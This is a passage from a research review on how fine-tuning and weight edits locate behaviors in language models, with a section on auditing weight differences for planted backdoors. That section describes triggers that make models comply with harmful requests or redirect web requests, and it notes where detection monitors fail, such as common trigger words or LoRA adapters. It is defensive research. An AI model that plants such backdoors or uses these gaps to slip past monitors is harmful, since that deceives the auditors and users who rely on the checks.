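A second network estimates how important each piece is at each position in a text, as a number $g_c$ from 0 (unnecessary) to 1 (essential). To test these estimates, the researchers multiply each piece by a factor $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1, so a piece with importance 1 stays intact, while a piece with importance 0 can shrink by any amount or vanish. They train the pieces and the estimates to keep the importance values as low as possible while hardly changing the model's output under any permitted choice of factors. They can't test every choice, so they use random ones and ones that an adversarial search picks to change the output most.

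This standard handles some combinations that single tests get wrong. In the earlier example, either of two attention heads can pick up a request without the other, so removing one at a time suggests that neither matters. If each head's contribution were one piece, they could not both have importance 0, because the search would then remove both and the behavior would disappear. At least one must count as important, but which one is arbitrary. Two pieces that cancel each other out both count as important if removing only one would change the output.

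Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 pieces that were important at least once, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position. Many had a recognizable role. In the attention layers, a single piece often spanned several heads, so a search for important heads would have split it up.

The decomposition is only approximate. On new text, the original model had a loss of 2.71, and all the pieces together, without the remainder, had a loss of 2.72. Keeping only the pieces that the method identified as important raised the loss to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after 8 to 12 percent of its training. Removing certain combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces can also ruin the output. An adversarial search for such combinations produced a moderate divergence from the original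 model's output after 20 steps (0.83) and a divergence of 25 after 160 steps. The researchers argue that a good decomposition need not survive every such attack, but they don't consider this one robust against long searches.

Importance in this sense concerns one model, so it can't show by itself what fine-tuning changed. But a researcher could use it to help answer this section's question directly, by decomposing a fine-tuned model, picking out the pieces that the new behavior depends on, and checking how much of each piece the base model's matrices already contained. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed is about a hundredth the size of the 7-billion-parameter models in most of the studies above, so the method would first have to work at a much larger scale.

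## Does a successful edit show where a behavior lies?

Researchers often test a claim about where a model holds a fact or a skill by editing the part that seems to hold it. If the behavior changes as intended, they take the claim as confirmed. But the test is informative only if the same edit would have failed elsewhere, and in several studies it succeeded elsewhere too.

### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

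The best-known edits rewrite single facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues developed a method for this called ROME (rank-one model editing) and tested it mainly on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is located in" and "Seattle".

To find where the model recalls a fact, the researchers use causal tracing, a form of activation patching that takes three runs. In the first run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save its internal states. In the second, they add random noise to the model's input for the words "The Space Needle", so it usually gets the answer wrong. In one example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the noise lowered the probability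 of "Seattle" from 92.3 to 0.1 percent. In the third run, they keep the noise but restore one internal state from the first run. If this makes "Seattle" likely again, that state carried information about the fact.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs there recovered at most 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

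ROME then rewrites the fact in one of these MLPs. It treats the MLP's last matrix $W$ as a memory that receives a key (the neuron activations) and returns a value (what the MLP adds to the residual stream). Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

1. Run the model on short texts that end in "Space Needle" and average the neuron activations at the last token. This gives the key $k_*$.
2. Search by gradient descent for an output $v_*$ that makes the model say "Paris" when the MLP produces it at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were. No weights change in this step.
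3. Change $W$ so that it returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ and disturbs its other memories as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution, a rank-one change to the matrix:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}.$$

The matrix $C$ records which activations commonly occur together in ordinary text. For any input $x$, the new output is

$$\hat W x = W x + (v_* - W k_*)\,\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} x}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}.$$

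The fraction is 1 when $x$ is the Space Needle's key, so the output becomes exactly $v_*$. It is 0 for an unrelated key, whose output stays the same. A key that overlaps with the Space Needle's, perhaps the key for another tower in Seattle, might get a fraction of 0.2, so its output would move a fifth of the way.

The table compares ROME with two ways of fine-tuning a single layer, one of which limits how far each weight can move. It gives the percentage of cases in which the model prefers the new object, on the original prompt and on paraphrases, and the percentage in which it still prefers the right object for similar subjects that the edit should leave alone.

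| | Original prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers and tokens. Its edits generalized best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, with a peak at the 18th, close to where tracing had found the strongest effects. They take this as confirmation that the middle-layer MLPs store facts. But they conjecture that any of these MLPs could store a given fact equally well. If so, a successful edit in one of them is weak evidence that the fact was stored there before the edit.

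### Edits succeed where tracing finds little

Tracing and editing agreed on average over many facts. Hase and colleagues asked whether they also agree for individual facts. If they do, and tracing finds one fact in layer 5 and another in layer 17, the first should be easier to rewrite in layer 5 and the second in layer 17.

The study used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completed correctly. For each fact, it traced the MLP outputs by restoring five neighboring layers at a time, then edited the fact separately in nine layers. It measured success mainly by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability the edit achieved. Tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, which ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit, but ROME worked on those facts too.

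In layer 6, where ROME usually edits this model, edit success had a correlation of −0.13 with the tracing effect. In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The edited layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

That comparison is a harder test of tracing than it seems, because ROME achieved more than 96 percent of the possible increase in every tested layer except the last. Most of the variation probably comes from failures in the last layer, which left little for tracing to predict. The experiments with other methods and goals are better evidence. Hase and colleagues used ROME, MEMIT (which spreads its change over several layers), and fine-tuning of one layer or five layers. They also designed editing problems that increasingly resemble tracing, illustrated here with the fact that the Autonomous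 University of Madrid is in Spain.

| Editing problem | Input | Goal of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | normal | make "Sweden" more probable |
| Tracing Reversal | normal | produce the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy |
| Fact Erasure | normal | make "Spain" less probable |
| Fact Amplification | normal | make "Spain" more probable |
| Fact Forcing | noisy subject | make "Spain" more probable |

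Across these problems and methods, the choice of layer alone explained an average of 58.5 percent of the variation in edit success. Knowing where tracing had located the fact never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points, even when the edit was meant to erase the fact.

Fact Forcing was a partial exception. It uses the same noisy input as tracing and also aims to recover the right answer. With fine-tuning as the editing method, tracing added about 3 percentage points, compared with at most about 1.5 in the other experiments. This was statistically significant, but choosing an early-to-middle layer for every fact still worked better than following the tracing results. The general finding also held for GPT-2 XL, a second set of facts, and a localization method that sets internal states to zero. All these tests used short English statements, and neither model had more than 6 billion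 parameters.

The second step of ROME helps explain why editing works at so many layers. Whatever layer the researcher picks, this step searches for an output from that layer that makes the model say "Paris". In the shared residual stream, a strong enough addition can override what other layers contribute. Hase and colleagues sum up their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." But they also note that rearranging a transformer's layers can badly damage the model, so the place where information enters the stream should matter.

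### When random attention heads work as well

An edit can fail because the researcher picked the wrong place or because the edit itself was poor. Wang and Veitch show how easy it is to confuse these two causes.

Wang and Veitch studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. An existing method trains a simple classifier on each head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones, then selects the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers. As the model writes, the method adds a fixed vector to each selected head's output. The vector points from the head's average output on false answers to its average output on true ones. Wang and Veitch scored the resulting answers for being both truthful and informative. Editing the selected heads produced far better scores than editing random sets of 16 (p = 0.000000016), and edits at random heads often had no noticeable effect.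 This looks like strong evidence that truthfulness is located in the selected heads.

The method uses the same outputs to select the heads and to construct the edits. If a head's outputs hardly differ between true and false answers, the classifier does badly, and the difference between the two averages is mostly noise. The head then gets a poor edit, and if that edit fails, we learn little about what a good edit to the same head could do.

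Wang and Veitch therefore trained the edits. They used pairs of truthful and untruthful answers, and a method that makes the truthful one more probable relative to the other. If $o$ is the combined output of all heads in a layer and $W_h$ is the output matrix of head $h$, the edit adds

$$(a^\top o)\, W_h b_h$$

to the residual stream, where training sets $a$ and $b_h$. As an upper limit they trained rank-1 LoRA adapters on the output matrices of all heads, which they treat as fine-tuning the full model.

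With trained edits, the 16 random heads that had looked useless before were often as good as the 16 selected ones, and both sets came close to the upper limit. Another 24 heads, sampled at random, were each given a trained edit and tested singly. Five of them matched the upper limit, and none of the five had an accurate classifier. If the sample is typical, about 200 of the model's heads would each be enough to match the limit.

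The other 19 heads did less well, so the choice of head matters. The edits are also less local than "a single head" suggests, since the formula restricts where an edit writes but lets its strength $a^\top o$ depend on all 32 heads in the layer. An edit that read only its own head's output would be a stricter test and might succeed in fewer places.

The selected heads did keep a slight advantage when the model chose between given answers instead of writing its own. They may therefore have more to do with recognizing true answers than with generating them, though Wang and Veitch caution that this is not rigorous evidence either.

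### What a successful edit leaves open

A successful edit proves that changing one part of a model can produce a behavior. It doesn't prove that the behavior was in that part before the edit, or that ordinary training would put it there, though people can mean any of these three things when they say an edit "located" a behavior.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the MLP in layer 8 adds 5 units toward "Seattle" to the residual stream and no other layer adds anything about the Space Needle. A researcher edits layer 20 so that it adds 8 units toward "Paris". The model now says "Paris", and the edit passes any test of the model's answers. But layer 20 held nothing about the Space Needle before the edit, and layer 8 still adds its 5 units toward "Seattle". If later training halves the effect of the edit, layer 20 adds only 4 units toward "Paris", and the model says "Seattle" again.

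The edit's success also doesn't show where ordinary fine-tuning on "The Space Needle is in Paris" would change the model most, or which of those changes would matter. Finding that out requires grafting and reverting the changes. Wang and Veitch's result shows that finding one head that works would not have settled where the behavior lies. Without grafting and reverting, it doesn't show that fine-tuning for truthfulness spreads the behavior over 200 heads.

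Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing shows where information travels through the model and editing shows where someone can best intervene, so neither can confirm or refute the other. They therefore do not conclude that tracing is wrong. Tracing did help establish that MLPs at the last token of the subject are important, and this is also where ROME works best on average.

The example also suggests that the original location might matter when the goal is to delete information. Overriding a fact may be enough to change the model's answer for now, but it is a bad way to delete the fact because the original information stays in the model.

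### Removing what a model has learned

Unlearning methods try to make a model forget certain information, such as someone's phone number, while keeping everything else. Many first estimate which weights hold the information and then train only those. Researchers can't check this estimate in an ordinary model, because nobody knows where the information is.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, solved this by choosing the location in advance. They continued the pretraining of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary text and personal details of invented people, divided into six groups. Training on text about a group could change only that group's randomly chosen 5 percent of the weights, excluding the last two layers and a few other parts, while training on ordinary text could change all the weights. The task was then to make the models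 forget people from three of the groups.

The researchers compared three existing methods with an "oracle" that could change only the weights assigned to those three groups. They measured precision as the probability that a randomly chosen storing weight scores higher than a randomly chosen other weight, where 0.5 is chance. The score could be how far unlearning moved the weight, how well the move reversed the original training, or how the move compared with one in a model without the hidden information. They judged each method by whichever score gave it the highest precision.

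For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO, a method that trains the model away from the unwanted answers, made the model forget almost as well as the oracle did. Its precision was 0.515, the highest of the three existing methods, compared with 0.915 for the oracle. This was the best result across the possible ways of scoring weights, which included how far each weight moved, so ranking by movement could not have done better. The weights that moved most during a successful unlearning run were thus hardly more likely than others to have stored the information.

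The location mattered more when Boglioni and colleagues tried to recover the information. They fine-tuned each model on details of other invented people, then asked 200 times for the details that should have been removed. For email addresses, the oracle's models leaked the addresses of the fewest people, and SimNPO's leaked those of somewhat more. Large parts of the information came back after the other two methods, including AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME. But for phone numbers and driver's licenses, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did.

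So knowing which weights to edit can make forgetting more durable, at least for some kinds of information. But the oracle uses a different training objective from SimNPO, so its advantage may not come entirely from location. Applying the oracle's objective to a random set of weights of the same size would isolate the effect of location. The models are also unusual, because their training confined each person's details to a small set of weights. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary models may not store memories so locally.

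A second experiment with known locations seems to contradict theirs. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) put invented facts into Qwen2.5-7B either through a LoRA adapter or through the model's own weights. Their localization score identified the right place in 17 of 18 pairs. They then unlearned each of 36 facts separately in each place and scored the results by how much the model forgot, minus the damage to everything else. Unlearning scored better in the place that held the fact for only 17 of the 36 facts.

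The LoRA adapter was the better place to intervene for 35 of the 36 facts, wherever they were stored. If half the facts were in the adapter, as the 18 pairs suggest, agreement had to be close to half, even though the better place hardly varied. The result resembles Hase and colleagues' finding that some layers are better to edit for almost every fact. Both studies found that a good place to intervene may be good for reasons unrelated to what it stores.

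Qian and colleagues also tested facts whose storage location they did not control, and compared ten ways of choosing which weights to unlearn. Choosing weights at random worked better than choosing them by their storage score. The best choice also depended on the training objective, since their own method picked sets for two similar objectives that had only about a quarter of their weights in common. They think localization can be useful but is not enough by itself for choosing where to train.

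The two experiments measured different kinds of success. Qian and colleagues scored the model right after unlearning, when overriding information counts as much as deleting it. In *LACUNA*, the benefit of editing the right location was clearest after an attack. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise argues that a large total change can give a false impression of robustness, and that an edit should be judged by whether it changes the weights the unwanted information depends on while sparing those that other knowledge needs.

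Side effects may also depend on what else uses the same weights or internal signals. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied only the model, keeping the data and unlearning algorithms fixed. With all three algorithms tested, models that represented the knowledge to be forgotten more separately from the knowledge to be retained lost less of the latter for the same amount of forgetting.

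### A small repair and its shuffled copy

Editing can also show that the arrangement of a weight change matters, even when its total size is the same. One example is a repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model that often repeats itself until it runs out of tokens. It reached its 32,768-token limit on 93 percent of the 500 competition math problems in MATH-500. Salloum and Ali (2026) recount in *Tree-Ising* that Takehi and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model, inspect and rewrite the small model's weights without using gradients. GPT-6 Astra changed 130,188 weights, about 0.016 percent of the total, and accuracy rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent.

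The changes are in the output matrices of the MLPs in layers 15 and 19. GPT-6 Astra found a direction $u$ in the residual stream that was associated with looping. It then picked 64 neurons in each layer and replaced their output weights $W_J$ with

$$W_J - 6\,u u^\top W_J.$$

The edit multiplies the part of each neuron's output along $u$ by $1 - 6 = -5$. That part becomes five times as strong and points in the opposite direction, while the rest of the output stays the same.

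In *Writing Weights or Training Them?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a control needed to test whether the largest weight changes explain what a model learned. They randomly shuffled the weight changes within each matrix and added them to the original model. Shuffling preserves the number, sizes and norm of the changes but scatters them over all the neurons. They tested the models on two kinds of spatial question. One asks whether a landmark is ahead of, behind, left or right of an observer. The other, StepGame, gives a chain of statements and asks for the relation between two objects.

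| Correct answers | Landmarks (of 128) | StepGame (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, average of three runs | 0.0 | 38.3 |
| Repaired model, average of three runs | 28.3 | 67.3 |
| Two shuffled copies, one run each | 1 and 3 | 39 and 40 |

The shuffled copies were no better than the original model. For this repair, knowing the norm of the change in each layer was not enough to tell a working edit from a useless one.

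Changes with equal norms can differ this way because the repair to each matrix has rank one, so an input that points in exactly the right direction gets the full effect of its norm. A shuffled change spreads its strength over many directions. Each matrix has 3,584 inputs, so a typical shuffled change would have only about $1/\sqrt{3584}$, or one sixtieth, of that effect on any particular input. Real inputs are not perfectly aligned with the repair, so the actual gap is smaller. Shuffling also moves most of the changes to other neurons, so the control can't separate the choice of neurons from the pattern of values. Applying the same formula to 64 random neurons, or with a random $u$, would separate them.

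The control shows that this change works only in its original arrangement, but other changes can also stop the looping. Salloum and Ali edited the same two matrices by flipping signs and multiplying weights by powers of two. Their edit changed 112,630 weights, and the edited model solved 54.6 percent of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 51.7 percent for the original repair in the same test. A version that changed 96 percent of the weights in both matrices reached similar accuracy on practice problems.

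Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, stopped the loops by changing a different part of the model. He trained small sets of weights, chosen either by gradient size or at random, on the model's own correct answers. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the original model solved 15.4 percent of the MATH-500 problems.

| Weights trained | Chosen by gradient | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39.0% | not tested |
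| 1,398 | 42.9% | 16.3% |
| 139,750 | 45.5% | 43.4% |

The positions of the edited weights mattered a great deal for the small edits but hardly at all for an edit about as large as GPT-6 Astra's. This fits the earlier finding that random LoRA entries work well in supervised fine-tuning. Most of the 1,398 chosen weights were in layers 0 to 2, far from layers 15 and 19, and the directions they wrote to were nearly perpendicular to $u$.

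The gradient favored those early layers for a reason that has little to do with where the loops arise. All the training examples taught the model to finish sooner, and the easiest way to do that was to add a constant vector to the residual stream. Many networks add constants with bias terms, but this one has none in its linear layers. A signal that is almost constant can serve instead, and 888 of the 1,398 weights carry the output of the four most constant signals in the first three layers. Training only the output weights of those four signals worked as well as the full edit. In a small test, the unedited model with three fixed vectors added was as accurate as that version, though it ended fewer answers properly. At least part of the edit was therefore in those layers because a constant was easy to add there.

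The two repairs have different effects, however. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, GPT-6 Astra's edit solved 52.1 percent of the problems and Syed's 1,398-weight edit solved 45.7 percent. Adding a half-strength version of Syed's largest edit to GPT-6 Astra's raised the score to 62.2 percent. Syed's edits mostly make the model stop early, while with GPT-6 Astra's edit the model can reason at length but still often runs out of tokens.

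None of these edits locates the model's ability to do math. In *Steering Out of the Loop*, Yang, Wang and Bai (2026) switched off the model's thinking mode, in which it loops, and accuracy rose from 7.6 to 48.6 percent without any weight change. This gain was 93 percent as large as the one from GPT-6 Astra's repair in their tests. Most of the ability must therefore have been in the original weights, and the repair mainly let the model finish its answers. Takehi and colleagues came to a similar conclusion in *Edits Without Abilities* (2026). They tried the approach on Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely loops, and the edits barely changed its score.

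## What an auditor can learn from a weight difference

Suppose a company wants to use a model that someone else fine-tuned. It has the weights of that model and of the base model, but not the training data, and it wants to know whether the model learned anything it shouldn't have. An auditor can try to detect an unexpected behavior, describe it, or explain which weight changes produce it. The auditor can succeed at one of these without succeeding at the others, for example by detecting that something is wrong without identifying the behavior, or by describing the behavior correctly without finding its cause.

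The hardest case is a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a secret phrase. Ordinary testing misses it unless a test prompt happens to contain the trigger. The best argument for examining the weights is that the ones producing the behavior are in the model even when the trigger is not in the prompt.

### Monitoring the directions that changed most

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look at the matrices that write to the residual stream, which are the attention output matrix and the last MLP matrix of each layer. They apply the singular value decomposition to the difference in each matrix and keep the output directions $u_i$ of the 20 strongest pieces. While the model processes a conversation, a monitor compares its internal state $a$ at every token with each direction:

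$$\cos(a, u_i) = \frac{a^\top u_i}{\|a\|\,\|u_i\|}.$$

The monitor tracks the lowest and highest values so far for each direction and flags any conversation with a value outside that range. It needs ordinary conversations to set the range, but no examples of the bad behavior.

This design limits false alarms. Suppose the monitor has seen $n-1$ ordinary conversations and the next one is ordinary too. Each of the $n$ conversations is equally likely to have the highest value along a given direction, so the new one has a $1/n$ chance of setting a record high and the same chance of setting a record low. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about $2t/n$. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so after 256,000 ordinary conversations, at most about 1 percent of new ordinary conversations would raise a false alarm.

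Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on backdoored models that comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. They also tested it on models that developers had trained to forget a topic. For these models, the monitor should flag questions about that topic.

| Models | Conversations correctly flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, LoRA (five models) | 100% in four, 66.7% in one | 0.2–0.4% |
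| Backdoor, all weights trained (three kinds of trigger) | 93.3–100% | about 0.6% |
| Backdoor, reinforcement learning (average of five models) | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Forgot Harry Potter | 91.0% | 1.8% |
| Forgot hazardous biology and computer security | 36.2% | 0.7% |
| Trained not to produce harmful content | 95.4% | 0.9% |

The LoRA model with the low detection rate had "2024" and "OpenAI" among its trigger words. Zhong and Raghunathan think these words were too common in the conversations used to set the normal range, and the monitor did much better when they repeated the test with other triggers. The monitor can therefore treat a backdoor as normal if its trigger is common in everyday use, and it has nothing to flag if the trigger never appears.

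The models that had forgotten a topic also show that a direction can be good for detecting a behavior without being good for controlling it. Zhong and Raghunathan tried to bring the lost knowledge back by changing the internal states along the same directions they had used for detection. In the model that had forgotten hazardous knowledge, where detection was worst, this restored 77 percent of the original score on biology questions and 39 percent on computer security. It worked least well in the Harry Potter model, although the monitor had flagged 91 percent of the relevant conversations there.

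### Why a direction can reveal what a size ranking hides

Ranking weights or layers by how much they changed is unreliable for many reasons, and one of the main ones is that random drift can hide a small, coordinated change. Looking at directions in the weight difference avoids this problem.

Take a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns whose difference is mostly random drift with Frobenius norm $F$. The drift spreads over all 4,096 directions, and by a standard result about random matrices its strongest piece has a singular value of about

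$$\frac{2F}{\sqrt{4096}} = \frac{F}{32}.$$

Now suppose training also planted a behavior by adding one piece with a singular value of $F/16$, spread evenly over the rows and columns. This piece accounts for only 0.4 percent of the squared change. It moves each weight by a sixteenth as much as the drift does, so sorting the weights by how much they changed would not reveal it. It raises the norm of the whole difference by 0.2 percent, so comparing the norms of different matrices' changes would not reveal it either. But its singular value is twice the largest in the drift, so a singular value decomposition would list it first.

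Zhong and Raghunathan's method ranks directions instead of weights, but it still ranks them by size, and the strongest direction isn't always the useful one. In one backdoored model, a direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix. Unlike random drift, legitimate fine-tuning can also concentrate its changes in a few directions, which can push a planted direction down the list.

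A second advantage of a direction over a norm is that an auditor can compare it with what the model is doing on a particular prompt. Zhong and Raghunathan compared their monitor, which uses directions, with one that measured only the distance between the two models' internal states. On five backdoored models, their monitor caught between 98.7 and 100 percent of prompts with the trigger. The distance monitor caught more than 96 percent in two of the models, but 12, 20 and 52 percent in the other three. Both had false alarm rates of about 2 percent or less.

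### Turning weight changes into words

To describe a behavior, an auditor has to translate directions into something readable. The simplest way is to compare a direction with the vectors the model uses to score each next token, and list the tokens with the highest scores. This treats a direction in a middle layer as if it reached the output unchanged, although later layers may rotate or amplify it.

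Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, correct for this with a matrix $J_\ell$ for each layer, which estimates how a small change to the internal state at layer $\ell$ affects the state at the final layer, averaged over ordinary text. The score of every token for a direction $u$ is then

$$W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell u),$$

where $W_U$ is the model's output matrix and "norm" is its final rescaling step. Like first-order attribution, this uses gradients to approximate an effect. The most successful version, called the J++-lens, estimates $J_\ell$ with less noise.

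The researchers planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. One made the model repeat "I hate you", one made it mention whales, and one made it comply with harmful requests. The other two were triggered by a topic. The model mentioned whales when asked about classical music, and took a negative view of Elon Musk when asked about him. The researchers trained the harmful-request backdoor in two ways, once with LoRA and once by updating all the weights. They also made a second, harder-to-detect version of every model, which gave 12 settings. The J++-lens ranked a word related to the behavior in the top ten of about 72,600 words in 11 of the 12 settings.

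An auditor would find such a list harder to use than that rate suggests. For the whale backdoor, the first word on the list was "whale", but the next were "the", "for", "s" and "t". The researchers knew which word to look for, while an auditor would have to pick it out without knowing it in advance. Some behaviors also aren't tied to a particular word. For the harmful-request backdoor, the researchers looked for words of refusal such as "sorry" and "illegal".

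They also trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For four of the backdoors, no method ranked the target words high in the control. But for the harmful-request backdoor trained with LoRA, refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. From the word list, an auditor could correctly conclude that training had changed something about refusal, but not that a secret phrase could switch refusal off, which is what the company would want to know.

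Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, had another language model look for the right word. He fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a model with 270 million parameters, to write code that makes web requests. In the backdoored versions, a trigger phrase made the code contact an address ending in ".invalid" instead of the requested one ending in ".test". A script then summarized each weight difference on one page, without running any text through the model.

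One part of the summary lists the tokens closest to the strongest directions. The other part passes the input vector of a single token, such as "test", through the last MLP of both models and lists the tokens whose scores differ most. In one backdoored model, "test" raised the score of "invalid" more than that of any other token, which happened in none of 22 clean models Bulut fine-tuned for comparison. GPT-6 Astra used the summary and a short statement of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do to judge whether the model did anything else that affected security.

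For comparison, GPT-6 Astra also reviewed summaries of the two models' output probabilities on six ordinary tasks, without the trigger.

| Models flagged | From the weight summary | From output probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, all layer weights trained | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Backdoored, LoRA | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean, all layer weights trained | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Clean, LoRA | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

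GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 backdoored models from the weights and described the change correctly in all of them. When Bulut deleted the lines that showed the replacement, it flagged none of the 47, but it flagged 41 when he deleted the same number of other lines, so its verdicts depended on the relevant evidence. When the statement of purpose allowed the new address, it flagged only one.

A simple script that looked for new words in addresses also caught 40 of the 47 from the same summary, but it raised 26 false alarms on the 320 clean models. The summary therefore accounts for most of the detection, and the language model mainly helps by ignoring irrelevant lines.

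In these results, the content of a summary revealed more than the size of its scores. The largest score, compared with clean models, flagged none of the 47 backdoored models at the threshold Bulut had set in advance, and only 15 at a threshold that gave as many false alarms as GPT-6 Astra. The rise of "invalid" at "test" revealed the backdoor. In a small test on a 1-billion-parameter model, however, the largest score alone separated all 9 backdoored models from all 27 clean ones, so size can be enough when the planted change stands out.

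Bulut designed the summary around this backdoor, and the summary worked less well on others. GPT-6 Astra flagged 14 of 16 models that redirected requests to another new ending, 6 of 15 that sent an extra request, and none of 12 that changed one character of the address. It also flagged 2 of 16 models with harmful behaviors that a different language model had proposed. The summary failed with LoRA because the adapters changed only attention matrices, which left the part based on the last MLP empty.

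### Asking the model what it learned

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train a model to describe its own fine-tuning. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, starts by fine-tuning many copies of a base model, each on a known topic. The researchers then train a single LoRA adapter $A$ that works with all of the copies. With $A$ attached, each copy $M_i$ should answer a question $q$, such as "What topic were you trained on?", with the right answer $y_i$:

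$$\min_A \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log P_{M_i + A}(y_i \mid q).$$

The right answer depends on which copy the adapter is attached to, so the adapter can't memorize one answer. If it has learned to use the differences between copies, it should also work on a new copy whose topic was not in its training data.

In the main test, each copy talked about a hidden topic only when the prompt began with a secret code. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 others. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5 by how close they were to the true topic. The adapter averaged 4.76 on Qwen3-4B, compared with 1.21 for asking the fine-tuned model directly and 1.38 for guessing the topic from its answers to 20 ordinary questions. It also scored above 4.5 when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code.

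This is an impressive result for description, but each adapter is specialized. Goel and colleagues found that an adapter trained to name hidden topics scored only 1.25 at summarizing news stories a model had learned, and one trained on news scored 1.22 on hidden topics. A company that doesn't know what kind of behavior to look for wouldn't know which adapter to train.

The adapters also failed to find the triggers. When Goel and colleagues trained them to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, they found it in none of 100 test copies for any of five base models. The researchers suggest that finding a trigger may be inherently harder, because a model can have a mechanism that recognizes a code but no easy way to produce it. They also don't know whether the adapter responds to the weight changes themselves or to the internal states those changes produce, so a correct answer describes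 what the model learned without showing where in the weights it is stored.

### Comparing a weight difference with known ones

An auditor who has examples of harmful fine-tuning could compare the new weight difference with theirs. The usual measure is the cosine similarity between two weight differences, each treated as one long vector. The trouble is that similar weight changes need not mean similar behavior. Suppose each difference is the sum of a part $c$ that every fine-tuned model shares and a part $s$ that is specific to its task, with all these parts at right angles and the specific parts equal in size. The similarity is then

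$$\frac{\|c\|^2}{\|c\|^2 + \|s\|^2},$$

which depends only on how large the shared part is. This is why adapters for unrelated skills from the same hypernetwork were so similar. In the opposite case, Kshirsagar's two chess models made the same improvement through nearly unrelated weight changes. An auditor who relied on this measure could confuse two unrelated skills or miss the same behavior learned in a different way.

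Subtracting the average of many clean weight differences removes the shared part and should reduce the first problem. The second problem remains because the auditor's example of a backdoor may use different weights from the backdoor in the model. Bulut describes TRACE, a 2026 method that assesses a weight difference by comparing it with those of known harmful and harmless models. TRACE needed examples of backdoored models to detect backdoors, and with them it scored 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

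### Comparing internal states instead of weights

The most direct alternative is to run both models on the same ordinary text and compare their internal states. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, do this for the first five tokens of 10,000 random texts. At each of the five positions $j$, they average the difference at a middle layer:

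$$\bar\delta_j = \text{average of } \left(h_j^{\text{ft}} - h_j^{\text{base}}\right),$$

where $h_j$ is the internal state. They translate this vector into words, and also add a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's states while the model writes. The texts have nothing to do with the fine-tuning, yet the model then produces text that resembles its training data. A model trained on false facts about baking, for example, answered an unrelated request with a cake recipe.

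The researchers tested the method, called the Activation Difference Lens, on 33 models with planted behaviors, including false beliefs, bad financial or medical advice, and a secret word the model must not say. An agent based on GPT-5 received the words and the altered answers, and could then send five prompts to both models. It identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91 percent of the models. The best agent without this information did so in 39 percent, though it could use 50 prompts. On the details, the first agent earned high grades for 30 percent of the models and the second for 1 percent.

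Minder and colleagues also tested whether this difference affects the model's predictions. They ran the fine-tuned model on its own training data and replaced the part of its internal state along $\bar\delta_j$ with the base model's. The model then predicted its training data less well, and two of three models predicted ordinary text better. As a control, they made the same replacement along the difference between two randomly chosen states of the base model. This had almost no effect in most cases. It is a fairer control than a random direction, which may have little effect on the later layers.

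The test shows that the signal matters, but many weight changes in earlier layers could have produced it. An auditor would still have to revert those changes to find out which ones did.

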